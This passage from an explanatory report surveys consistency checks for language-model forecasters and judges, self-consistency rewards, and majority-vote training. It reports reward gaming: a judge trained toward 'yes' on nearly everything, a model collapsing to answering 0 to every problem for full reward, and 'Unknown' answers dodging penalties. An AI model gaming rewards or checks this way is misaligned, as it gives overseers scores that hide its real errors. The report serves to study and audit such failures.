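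This does not show that the lenient verdicts are wrong. Liao and colleagues note that courts also interpret a law's provisions in light of one another. Some of the largest changes involved style rules such as "Be concise and conversational", which may conflict with another of the 57 rules that asks for thoroughness. The researchers also found leniency on rules that should have no exceptions, such as those on preventing imminent harm, where it is more worrying.

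The separate verdicts can be wrong too. One "yes" decides the combined verdict, so small errors add up over a long list. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly reporting a violation of each rule, it would report at least one violation in 68% of responses that broke none of the 57 rules. Liao and colleagues checked for random errors by taking the median of five attempts at each verdict, and the inconsistency rates barely changed. Random errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the judge could still be misreading a rule the same way every time.

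To reduce the inconsistency, they trained Gemma-4-31B to make its overall verdict agree with its separate ones. Before training, a frozen copy judged each rule separately, twice for each conversation. These verdicts served as pseudo-labels, meaning training targets that come from the model itself. For rule i, let aᵢ be the fraction of the frozen copy's verdicts that were not "yes", and bᵢ the fraction that were "no". The reward r for an overall verdict is the estimated probability that it matches the combined separate verdicts:

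- "yes" earns 1 − a₁a₂…aₖ,
- "no" earns b₁b₂…bₖ,
- "unsure" earns a₁a₂…aₖ − b₁b₂…bₖ.

If the frozen copy was evenly split between "yes" and "no" on one rule and answered "no" on all the others, "yes" and "no" each earn 0.5. If it was evenly split on ten rules, "yes" earns 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999. The reward therefore strongly favours "yes" when a long list contains several doubtful rules.

The full reward is

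R = v × (r + 0.3 × r_int + 0.1 × r_comp).

Here r_comp is 1 if the reply gives a verdict on every rule exactly once, and r_int is 1 if it also gives an overall verdict that matches the verdicts on the rules. The validity gate, v, is 1 for a valid reply and 0 for an invalid one, such as an empty answer. Training needs this gate because a reply without a verdict cannot contradict anything. Multiplying the whole sum by v also prevents an invalid reply from earning the smaller rewards for format. The researchers added a separate penalty to stop training from changing how the model judges individual rules.

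On 500 conversations not used in training, Gemma's inconsistency rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. It changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, and it still used all three answers. The study reports no result on accuracy because the guidelines have no answer key, so training could have made the judge better at noticing violations or simply stricter. The study also notes that developers could equally well train the separate verdicts to match the overall one, so they must choose the direction.

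The same method worked less well with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The model's inconsistency also fell substantially, but it changed 81.6% of its overall verdicts and afterwards answered "yes" almost every time. An overseer learns very little from a judge that condemns nearly every response, and the validity gate cannot prevent this because "yes" is a valid reply.

Liao and colleagues also changed the rules while keeping the judge the same. An automated process reworded ambiguous rules and added others that stated which rules take priority. Under the two revised sets of rules, 17.8% and 21.4% of the conversations became consistent, while about 4% became inconsistent. A violation can therefore be a reason for an overseer to clarify the question before blaming the model.

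### Auditing and rewarding are different uses

Developers can use a consistency check as an audit, measuring violations without adjusting the model to reduce them, or as a reward, training the model on the violation score. A violation proves that there is an error in either case, but a low number of violations is much less reassuring if the model was trained on the score.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 sets of answers are incorrect and a check catches 60 of them. If, after training on this check, 180 sets are still incorrect but the check catches only six, violations have fallen by 90% but errors by only 10%.

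Testing on new questions does not solve this problem if the constraint stays the same. The 500 conversations in the judge study were new to Gemma, so they show that its consistency extended beyond the training examples. But they tested the same relation that the reward had encouraged, so Qwen could do well by saying "yes". A separate audit could use a different constraint. For example, it could add an obvious violation to a harmless response and check that the verdict changes from "no" to "yes". A judge that always says "yes" would fail because it would also say "yes" to the harmless version.

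Fluri and colleagues found that a change that improves a model's consistency on one check can worsen it on another. As a simple substitute for training, they instructed GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, which someone measuring only negation would have missed.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to forecast, then audited it by comparing it with the original model on the checks of Paleka and colleagues. The average arbitrage score improved from 0.010 to 0.003 on Consequence and from 0.016 to 0.004 on And. It worsened from 0.043 to 0.063 on Negation, a weakness that the general improvement could have hidden.

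An audit can also use more compute per case than a reward can. Comparing one overall verdict with separate verdicts on 57 rules takes 58 calls to the judge per case, which is manageable for a few hundred cases but takes a lot of compute over a long training run. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the models they compared had not been trained on the checks.

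Keeping the checks out of the reward does not fully protect an audit, because choosing models by their audit scores can also make those scores misleading. Liao and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest inconsistency on a set of 300 conversations. They then measured the results on a different set, because the chosen version might have done well on the first set partly by luck. A developer who repeatedly retrains a model until it passes an audit creates the same problem on a larger scale.

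## Do more consistent forecasters predict better?

Among language models not trained for consistency, those that contradict themselves less usually forecast better. This could help an overseer choose between models before anyone can score their forecasts. Attempts to improve a model's forecasts by making them more consistent have had mixed results.

### Forecasts of events in 2024

Paleka and colleagues compared violation scores with Brier scores on two sets of questions whose outcomes they knew. One set had 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024. The other had 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles, all about July and August 2024. All the events happened after the forecasters' training data ended.

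The researchers made 15 forecasters out of eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Some had to give a probability immediately, while others reasoned first. Most answered 5,000 sets of linked questions, 500 for each of the ten checks. The researchers excluded forecasters with Brier scores above 0.25, because including forecasters that do worse than guessing would have overstated how well consistency predicts accuracy.

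The table gives the correlation between violation scores and Brier scores across forecasters. The correlation can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage metric | Forecasting sites, frequentist metric | News, arbitrage metric | News, frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
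| Cond | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

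Cond and CondCond, which both involve conditional probabilities, have correlations of at least 0.69 in every column. Negation is a much less dependable predictor of accuracy, and on the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent about negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

One possible reason is that some forecasters stay close to 50%, which makes the Negation check easy to pass but leads to a poor Brier score. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything fails only But, Cond and CondCond, and those checks have the three highest arbitrage correlations on the news questions. The pattern is weaker on the questions from forecasting sites, where But has a correlation of only 0.20.

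At most 14 forecasters were left after the exclusions, so the correlations are imprecise. Even if all 14 were independent, the 95% interval for Cond's 0.71 would run from about 0.29 to 0.90. The intervals would be −0.05 to 0.81 for the combined news figure of 0.49 and −0.75 to 0.21 for Negation's −0.36, so either true value could be zero. The real uncertainty is larger, because several forecasters used the same model.

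Paleka and colleagues based their 3,000 checks for 2028 on 900 questions, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, it failed 66% of the Cond checks, 49% of the Negation checks and 7% of the Consequence checks. The researchers regard these scores, with many caveats, as the best available proxy for long-term forecasting ability. One important caveat is that their correlations come from questions that resolved within months, and nobody can yet tell whether the relationship holds over several years.

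### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger correlation among fifteen newer models. Their main test used 100 cases, each pairing a stock with a day between August and December 2025. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and forecast the next day's return. Across this test and their additional experiments, they collected 365,100 forecasts.

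More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. But the models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. Their average arbitrage profit varied about a hundredfold, while their Brier scores were all close to 0.2. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

Part of the correlation may arise because both scores used the same answers, so a random error in one answer would tend to worsen both. The training data of some newer models may also have included the actual returns, which would make their forecasts both more accurate and more coherent. That cannot explain why GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen models, because OpenAI released it before the first test date.

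Incoherence also causes some error directly. For Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, making its 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 0.1994, the model's average arbitrage profit. By the projection guarantee, this would reduce its Brier score by at least 0.1994²/14, or about 0.003, which is a noticeable part of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst Brier scores.

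A model's coherence also depends heavily on the prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range, its forecasts became more coherent. Its forecasts became less coherent when they added a relevant news headline, and much less coherent when they told it to count the returns in each range itself.

The researchers also added irrelevant notes to the prompts, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Most of these notes increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the writer claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. The researchers have not shown that the fifteen models would keep the same ranking under different prompts, so an overseer should compare models with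 identical prompts, and preferably with several versions of each.

The score also depends on which questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar added questions about two stocks' returns together, such as whether both would fall in particular ranges, the average profit rose by 0.0024. This increase is larger than GPT-OSS-120B's average of 0.0021 in the main test. A low score on a few loosely related questions is therefore not comparable with a low score on a closely linked set.

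They also asked about the first trading day after the second, fifth and tenth anniversaries of the original date. Average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each over three times the next-day figure, but they did not increase with how far ahead the forecast looked. These scores measure only coherence, since the outcomes won't be known until 2027, 2030 and 2035. They are also weak evidence about forecasting long-term change, because each question concerns a single day's return, not the stock's growth over the years in between.

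### Are capable models simply better at both?

A more capable model may make fewer logical mistakes and also know more about the world. Its capability would then explain both its consistency and its accuracy, so improving one would not necessarily improve the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation they found.

Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, compared with 0.92 and 0.71 for Cond. One reason may be that a stronger model can forecast worse than a weaker one if its training data ends earlier.

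We can use these figures to check whether ability, as measured by MMLU, could explain the results for Cond. Let a be the correlation between violation scores and Brier scores, b the correlation between MMLU error rates and Brier scores, and c the correlation between violation scores and MMLU error rates. The partial correlation is what remains of a after allowing for a straight-line effect of MMLU:

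(a − bc) / √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)].

Paleka and colleagues do not give c, but when a is larger than b, the partial correlation cannot be lower than

√[(a² − b²) / (1 − b²)],

which it reaches when c = b/a. For Cond, the minimum is 0.88 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.65 on the news questions. For the ten checks together, using the arbitrage metric, the minimum is about 0.34 and 0.33.

General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, therefore does not account for the Cond result in this group of forecasters. But the calculation is uncertain because the sample is small, and MMLU measures only some kinds of ability. Careful reading and skill at reasoning about uncertainty might still explain both consistency and accuracy. Such a common cause would matter little to an overseer choosing between models, because consistency would still indicate which model is likely to be better. It would matter much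 more to a developer, because training on the violation score could improve consistency without improving the ability behind it.

### When high confidence looks like consistency

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) describe a case in which the confidence measure that broke one constraint less often was also less useful. The models answered factual questions instead of making forecasts. In the main test, they measured a Qwen model's confidence in several ways, including asking it for the probability that its answer was right and counting how many of 16 sampled answers agreed.

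One check used two-step questions, such as where the director of a particular film was born. The researchers expected the model to be at least as confident when they gave it the director's name. Stated confidence broke this constraint on 4.9% of questions, compared with 31.0% for confidence based on repeated answers. But the model nearly always said it was almost certain, so its stated confidence had little room to fall when it was given the name.

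Stated confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.83 for repeated answers, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A different check did reveal the problem with stated confidence. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a question across attempts, its stated probabilities for them should have added up to no more than 1, but they typically added up to about 6.

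The 31.0% figure probably overstates how often the model was incoherent. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a film's director is a person they know was born in Paris. If they then learn that the director is someone else, they may be only 30% sure of the birthplace, but they have not contradicted themselves. The constraint holds only if learning the director's name does not overturn what the person believed, and it often does when the model got the first step wrong.

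Matta and colleagues also found that one measure can improve while another barely changes or gets worse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. When they told Llama 3 8B to think step by step, its calibration error fell by 22%, but its confidence still changed almost as much between paraphrases of the same question. They also compared Llama 3.1 70B with a version that had received further training on human preferences. The further-trained version was slightly better calibrated, but its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. These comparisons used only 200 questions per task.

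### Repairing a forecaster's answers

To find out whether consistency itself improves accuracy, one has to change a forecaster's consistency and then measure its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues did this with their repair tool, ArbitrageForecaster, which works in four steps:

1. Ask the model the original question.
2. Write the related questions that one check requires. For Negation, this is the question of whether the event will not happen.
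3. Ask the model each related question separately.
4. Calculate the consistent probabilities that give the bettor the largest guaranteed profit, and return the one for the original question.

For Negation and Paraphrase, the last step amounts to averaging two answers on the log-odds scale, log[p/(1 − p)]. If the model gives an event an 80% chance and its negation a 60% chance, the second answer implies a 40% chance of the event, and averaging 80% and 40% on this scale gives a repaired forecast of 62%.

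The repaired forecasts can still contradict one another, because the tool repairs each question using a different set of related questions. For example, suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The tool averages the first two answers to get about 55% for the original, and the last two to get about 65% for the first paraphrase. To reduce this gap, the researchers applied the tool again to its own repaired answers, for up to four rounds. They proved that if the answers settle at values strictly between 0 and 1, the violation score goes to zero.

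Repairing one question with all ten checks requires 49 model calls, so four rounds would require 49⁴, or nearly six million, and cost about $2,500 even with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini. The researchers therefore tried only a few checks on that model. For ExpEvidence, they adjusted each forecast up to four times, using a new related event each time, instead of applying the tool to its own answers. The table shows the results for the news questions.

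| Check used for the repair | Violation score on that check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| ExpEvidence, four related events | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

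Every repair improved consistency on the check it used, but the Negation repair made the forecasts less consistent overall. The inconsistency score rose from 0.062 to 0.131 on Cond and from 0.006 to 0.035 on And. The forecasts also became less accurate.

This is consistent with the theorem that projection improves the total score, because the theorem covers all the answers in a set, whereas the experiment measured accuracy only on the original question. In the example of 80% and 60%, suppose the event happens. The summed squared error of the two answers falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but the squared error on the original question rises from 0.04 to 0.14. The repair improves a bad answer to the negated question but worsens a good answer to the original. This will happen often if a model tends to misread negated questions, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in Fluri and colleagues' tests.

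The Paraphrase and ExpEvidence repairs improved the Brier score by about 0.01, but the gain may have come from something other than consistency. Averaging answers to several paraphrases cancels some random errors, which would help even if consistency were not a goal. ExpEvidence makes the model consider other events that may affect the outcome, such as a rise in interest rates when it forecasts a recession. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing this repair with a forecaster that simply thinks about the same related questions before answering.

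### Using past errors to decide which answer to change

ArbitrageForecaster gives equal weight to the direct answer and the answer implied by the negated question, even if one kind is usually better. Statisticians who forecast quantities that must add up, such as regional and national sales, can avoid this problem with methods such as MinT ("minimum trace") when they have records of past errors.

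Suppose a company forecasts sales of 60 in the north, 30 in the south and 100 in total. The regional forecasts add up to 90, which is 10 short of the total. Past forecasts had error variances of 4 for the north, 1 for the south and 5 for the total, and the three errors were unrelated. MinT divides the correction in proportion to these variances. It adds 4 to the north, adds 1 to the south and subtracts 5 from the total, giving 64 + 31 = 95. The southern forecast changes least because it has been the most reliable.

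In general, the reconciled forecasts are

S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ,

where ŷ lists the original forecasts, S is a table of zeros and ones that shows which regions belong to each total, and W contains the variances of the forecast errors and the relationships between them. If the original forecasts are unbiased and W is correct, no other linear method that keeps the forecasts unbiased and makes them add up has a smaller total error variance. In the example, the error variance falls from 4 to 2.4 for the north, from 1 to 0.9 for the south and from 5 to 2.5 for the total.

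The improvement depends on outcome labels as well as on the constraint, because someone has to compare past forecasts with actual sales to estimate W. We can tell from the constraint that the figures are 10 apart, but we need the history to decide how to divide the correction. A company that forecasts sales every month can collect this history quickly, but there may be nothing comparable for a single event in 2060. Reconciliation also cannot remove an error that all the forecasts share. If none of the three forecasts accounts for a coming recession, they can all be much too high even though they add up.

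For yes-or-no forecasts, a developer could apply the same idea by using past questions to test whether direct or negated wording produces better answers. The repair could then give more weight to the better wording.

### Asking the linked questions together

A simpler way to make answers consistent is to ask the model all the questions together, rather than separately as ArbitrageForecaster does. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock test, this reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence to about the level that rounding would cause.

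The improvement suggests that the model can apply the laws of probability to these questions when the related ones are identified. Its forecasts are not necessarily more accurate, though. GPT-OSS-120B was already so coherent that removing its remaining contradictions guarantees almost no reduction in its Brier score. Any larger reduction would have to come from reasoning differently about the stock, for instance by first considering how often large rises and falls occur.

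A forecasting contest provides some indirect evidence that considering related questions helps. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in one round of a Metaculus contest for AI systems. For a question about whether a country's first quarter of negative growth would come in the fall, the system also considered the same question for the summer and the winter. Contest entries differ in many ways, so the win does not show how much this technique contributed.

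### Training on outcomes

Consistency can also improve as a by-product of training for accuracy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, discussed in the previous section, trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions made from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The reward depended only on outcomes, not on consistency.

For most questions, the model had to name an answer and give a probability q that it was right. A correct answer earned 2 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earned −q², which combines a version of the Brier score with an extra point for being correct. Without the extra point, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the validation questions, because this carried almost no risk of a penalty. With the extra point, it did so on about 4%. Even a reward based on outcomes can therefore encourage degenerate answers.

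After training, the model had a better adapted Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions from May to August 2025. It also became somewhat more consistent on the checks that resolve in 2028. Its average arbitrage score fell from 0.031 to 0.026 (about 15%), and its average frequentist score fell from 0.172 to 0.165 (about 4%). The main text of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives larger improvements of 44% and 19%, but these do not match the paper's detailed results.

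Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues compared, scores on the Cond and CondCond checks had correlated most strongly with accuracy. But training hardly changed the frequentist scores for these two checks, and it improved their arbitrage scores by only 15% and 3%, far less than for And and Consequence. An overseer who judged the training by these two checks alone would have seen little sign that the model had become a better forecaster.

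This comparison is limited because the two tests differed. The accuracy test used open-ended questions about the next few months, and the model could consult recent news articles. The consistency test used yes-or-no questions about the years up to 2028, without any articles. A correlation across many different models may also be a poor guide to how one model changes during training.

### Forecasts that change as evidence arrives

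Another constraint links forecasts of the same event at different times. If forecasters expect to be more optimistic next month, they should be more optimistic now. Today's forecast should therefore equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is:

pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁ | what the forecaster knows at time t].

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of launching a product by 2030, and a test next month is equally likely to succeed or fail. If success would raise the forecast to 60%, failure must lower it to 20%. A forecaster who would give 60% after success and 40% after failure should already forecast 50%. ExpEvidence applies the same rule to a single piece of evidence.

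Researchers can test this property without knowing the final outcomes. For example, a model's forecasts on the same 1,000 questions might average 40% in January and 30% in February, after it has read the month's news. If the questions are varied enough that no single event explains the fall, the January forecasts were probably too high, judging by the later ones. Unlike a purely logical check, this test uses evidence about the world, from the news that arrived between the two sets of forecasts.

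Lee and colleagues propose a way to train on such evidence. A developer would ask a model about an event, ask again when more information is available, and use the later forecast as a pseudo-label for the earlier one. Minimising the average squared gap between the two pushes each earlier forecast towards the average of the later ones, as the martingale property requires. The method could use questions that have not resolved yet, and even ones too vague to have a definite outcome.

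Training earlier forecasts to match later ones works only if the later forecasts are good enough to learn from. A model satisfies the martingale property perfectly if tomorrow's forecast always equals today's, even when both are wrong. A mistaken belief that the new information doesn't correct will also affect both forecasts in the same way. Lee and colleagues recognise that errors in the later forecasts could make them unsuitable as training targets. A developer can reduce this danger by testing some of the later forecasts against outcome labels. Keeping the later forecasts fixed during each update also helps, because the model then can't match them to the earlier ones by making them worse.

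### Proposals for training on consistency

Lee and colleagues also propose, but do not test, rewarding a model for its answers to related questions. For an election forecast, these might include whether a candidate will lead the polls in October or form an alliance with a rival. A model that guessed the winner by luck would be unlikely to get all the related questions right. Because this reward would use the actual outcomes of the related questions, it would provide more evidence about the world than a reward for agreement alone. It could help with long-term forecasts if some of the related events happen much earlier than the main one.

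Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the violation score directly, by rewarding a model according to the arbitrage profit on a whole set of forecasts. This reward can be calculated exactly, so it may be less noisy than one based on another model's judgement. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on answers repaired by ArbitrageForecaster, then repairing the new model's answers and repeating the process. They leave open whether training for consistency would improve forecasting. In their own results, four rounds of Negation repairs made GPT-4o-mini's answers less accurate, so the choice of check used to produce the training data would probably matter.

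Matta and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning models directly against violations of entailment or the product rule was unexplored. To test whether it improves accuracy, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same questions and outcome labels, adding the consistency reward for only one. The developer would then compare their Brier scores on events that happened after training. Without the copy trained only on outcomes, any improvement might be due to more practice at forecasting.

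## What happens when language models are rewarded for agreeing with themselves?

A model should give the same answer each time it is asked the same question. This is the simplest symmetry constraint, because asking again doesn't change the question. Researchers have trained many language models to satisfy it, mostly on maths and science problems with known answers. They keep those answers out of the reward and use them to check whether training made the model more accurate or only more consistent. Nobody can check this yet for forecasts of 2060, so these experiments are the closest evidence of what a consistency reward does over a long training run.

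### Majority vote as a reward

The usual method treats the model's most frequent answer as if it were correct:

1. The model attempts a problem several times, for example 16.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each attempt that ends in this answer earns 1, and every other attempt earns 0.
4. Training makes the attempts that earned 1 more likely and the others less likely.
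5. The updated model attempts the next problems, and its own votes decide the new pseudo-labels.

Suppose seven of 16 attempts give 12, five give 15 and four give 20. The average reward is 7/16, or about 0.44, so each attempt that gave 12 has an advantage of about +0.56 and each of the others has about −0.44. These figures would be the same if the right answer were 15. If all 16 attempts agree, every advantage is zero, so training on that problem doesn't correct a unanimous mistake.

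He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where repeated rounds lead. Let p be the probability that an attempt ends in the majority answer. Training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current model, so a larger β means more resistance to change. If one round of training reached the best possible result, p would become

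p′ = p e^(1/β) / [p e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93% over three rounds, whether it is right or wrong. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. He et al. prove that the answer's probability approaches 100% if it keeps winning the vote and its probability rises every round. The result also requires that the steps don't shrink too quickly, because otherwise the probability could keep rising but level off below 100%. They call this effect sharpening, because training exaggerates the preferences the model had at the start.

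A developer could limit sharpening by penalizing divergence from a frozen copy of the original model. The formula would then apply only once, and p would stop at 64%. But this penalty is often too weak to matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed reference model with a penalty weight of β = 0.001, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰.

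To observe sharpening, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on one maths problem at a time, using a related reward for confidence in its own wording. On 22 of 25 problems, training made the model more confident in its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was right. On the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

They also trained the same model with majority votes on about 17,000 problems. At first it matched or beat a copy trained on the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tried many settings and four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Among the other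 rewards, rewarding the total probability of a reply made replies too short, since every extra word lowers that probability, and rewarding average certainty per word led to repetition.

Training runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more did not. In one test, the researchers picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model learned to repeat the wrong answers, but its scores on two other sets of problems improved. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. They also cite earlier work that attributes early gains to learning the expected answer format. Early gains under this reward are therefore weak evidence that the majority answers are correct.

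### When every answer is zero

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority-vote rewards. Its accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering every problem with 0. Since all its attempts agreed, each one earned the full reward of 1.

The paper includes two of these replies. One problem asks how to prepare a sucrose solution with a mole fraction of 0.0348 (meaning that 3.48% of the molecules are sucrose) using 100 g of water. The model's reasoning reached the correct amount, 68.4 g, but its final answer was 0. The other problem asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance of k times its speed. The reasoning reached the correct result, τ₀/k, but the final answer was again 0. The model could still solve both problems, but the reward had trained it to give final answers that did not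 depend on its solutions.

This is the same failure as answering 50% to every forecasting question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could game a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every maths problem. Their alternative checks each attempt's reasoning against its own final answer. At each step, they measure how likely the model is to give each of the answers its attempts produced. An attempt scores well if its own answer has the highest probability at most steps and no other answer overtakes it late on. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% on a standard maths test after this training, compared with 65.4% for the untrained model with worked examples in its prompt.

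In the sucrose problem, reasoning that pointed to 68.4 g should count against a final answer of 0. But the method can only compare different answers, so it can't count that reasoning against 0 once every attempt answers 0. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for exploring less likely lines of reasoning, partly to keep the answers from becoming identical.

Comparing answers to different questions would not necessarily expose the zeros either. Doubling the water should double the sugar, and answers of 0 pass that check because twice 0 is still 0. Substituting the answer into the original problem would expose the error, because water with no sugar has a sucrose mole fraction of 0, not 0.0348. This check works because it uses a fact about the solution as well as a relation between answers.

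In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved with majority votes on both maths and science, while the other models failed. Majority-vote training also improved a Llama model's accuracy once the researchers had trained it on about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text and then on 43,500 problems with the reasoning written out. This fits the sharpening result, since votes should help most when a model's usual answer already tends to be right. A developer would have trouble establishing that for a subject where nobody can check the model's answers.

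### Why wrong votes can still help

Sharpening cannot be the whole explanation. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on a maths test from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only strengthened the first majority on each problem, that accuracy could not have risen.

Their explanation is that a model learns from many problems at once. Each training step adds up the changes computed from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to the model's parameters. In batches of ordinary size, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. A single wrong label therefore does little damage, but many wrong labels can do more if their errors push the model in the same direction.

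Let B be the number of problems in the batch and ε the fraction with a wrong majority answer. Let ρₑ be the average alignment between the errors that wrong labels cause, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and let ρ_g be the same measure for the changes that correct labels would cause. R is the length of the total sideways error divided by the length of the correct update. If the individual errors and the individual correct changes are equally large, then

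R² = ε[1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g].

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, R is about 0.22 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.02 for a batch of 25,600. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct changes are, the same increase in batch size only lowers R from 0.35 to 0.30, and it never goes below that however large the batch.

Wilson and colleagues measured these quantities by computing the majority-vote update and the correct update from the same attempts. On Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the average alignment was between 0.007 and 0.022 for correct changes. For majority-vote errors it was below 0.001, about what a random reward would produce. On five models, the expected majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the correct one, within the margin of error. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on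 76 problems. The majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because the rest of the batch outweighed the wrong labels.

They then deliberately reversed some of the correct labels. Reversing up to 30% at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct replies and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. In one of those studies, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions scored 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when trained without errors. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted replies with the trigger word "python" reduced accuracy from 86% to 0.6%.

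These findings are compatible with the collapse to 0. Early in training, a model makes a different mistake on each problem, and the effects of these mistakes largely cancel. Answering 0 is a mistake the model can make on every problem, so once 0 starts to win votes, each further vote reinforces it. Wilson and colleagues' result also applies only to the direction of individual updates, and the model they trained on correct answers still ended with more accurate majority answers.

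Their work suggests asking whether a model's forecasting errors are specific to each question. Mistaken facts about individual companies or elections might cancel out across a large batch. General overconfidence, or a habit of overlooking the word "not", would distort many answers in the same direction, so adding more questions would not help.

### Labels that predict one another

A majority vote compares several answers to one question. Internal Coherence Maximization, the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compares labels across many questions instead. It starts with unlabelled statements, such as "this solution is correct" or "reply A is more helpful than reply B", and searches for a set of true and false labels that maximises

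U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − I.

Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label and P is the probability the model assigns to that label given the other statements and their labels. The sum measures mutual predictability, which is high when the labels follow a single idea that the model can recognise, such as mathematical correctness. I counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

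If mutual predictability is the only reward, a model can score well by giving every statement the same label, whether or not the label is correct. Suppose there are 100 comparisons in 50 mirrored pairs, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". If the labels are correct and the model predicts each one with 90% probability, the log probabilities sum to −10.5. If every label is "true", the model might predict each one with 99% probability because the pattern is obvious, which gives a higher score of −1.0.

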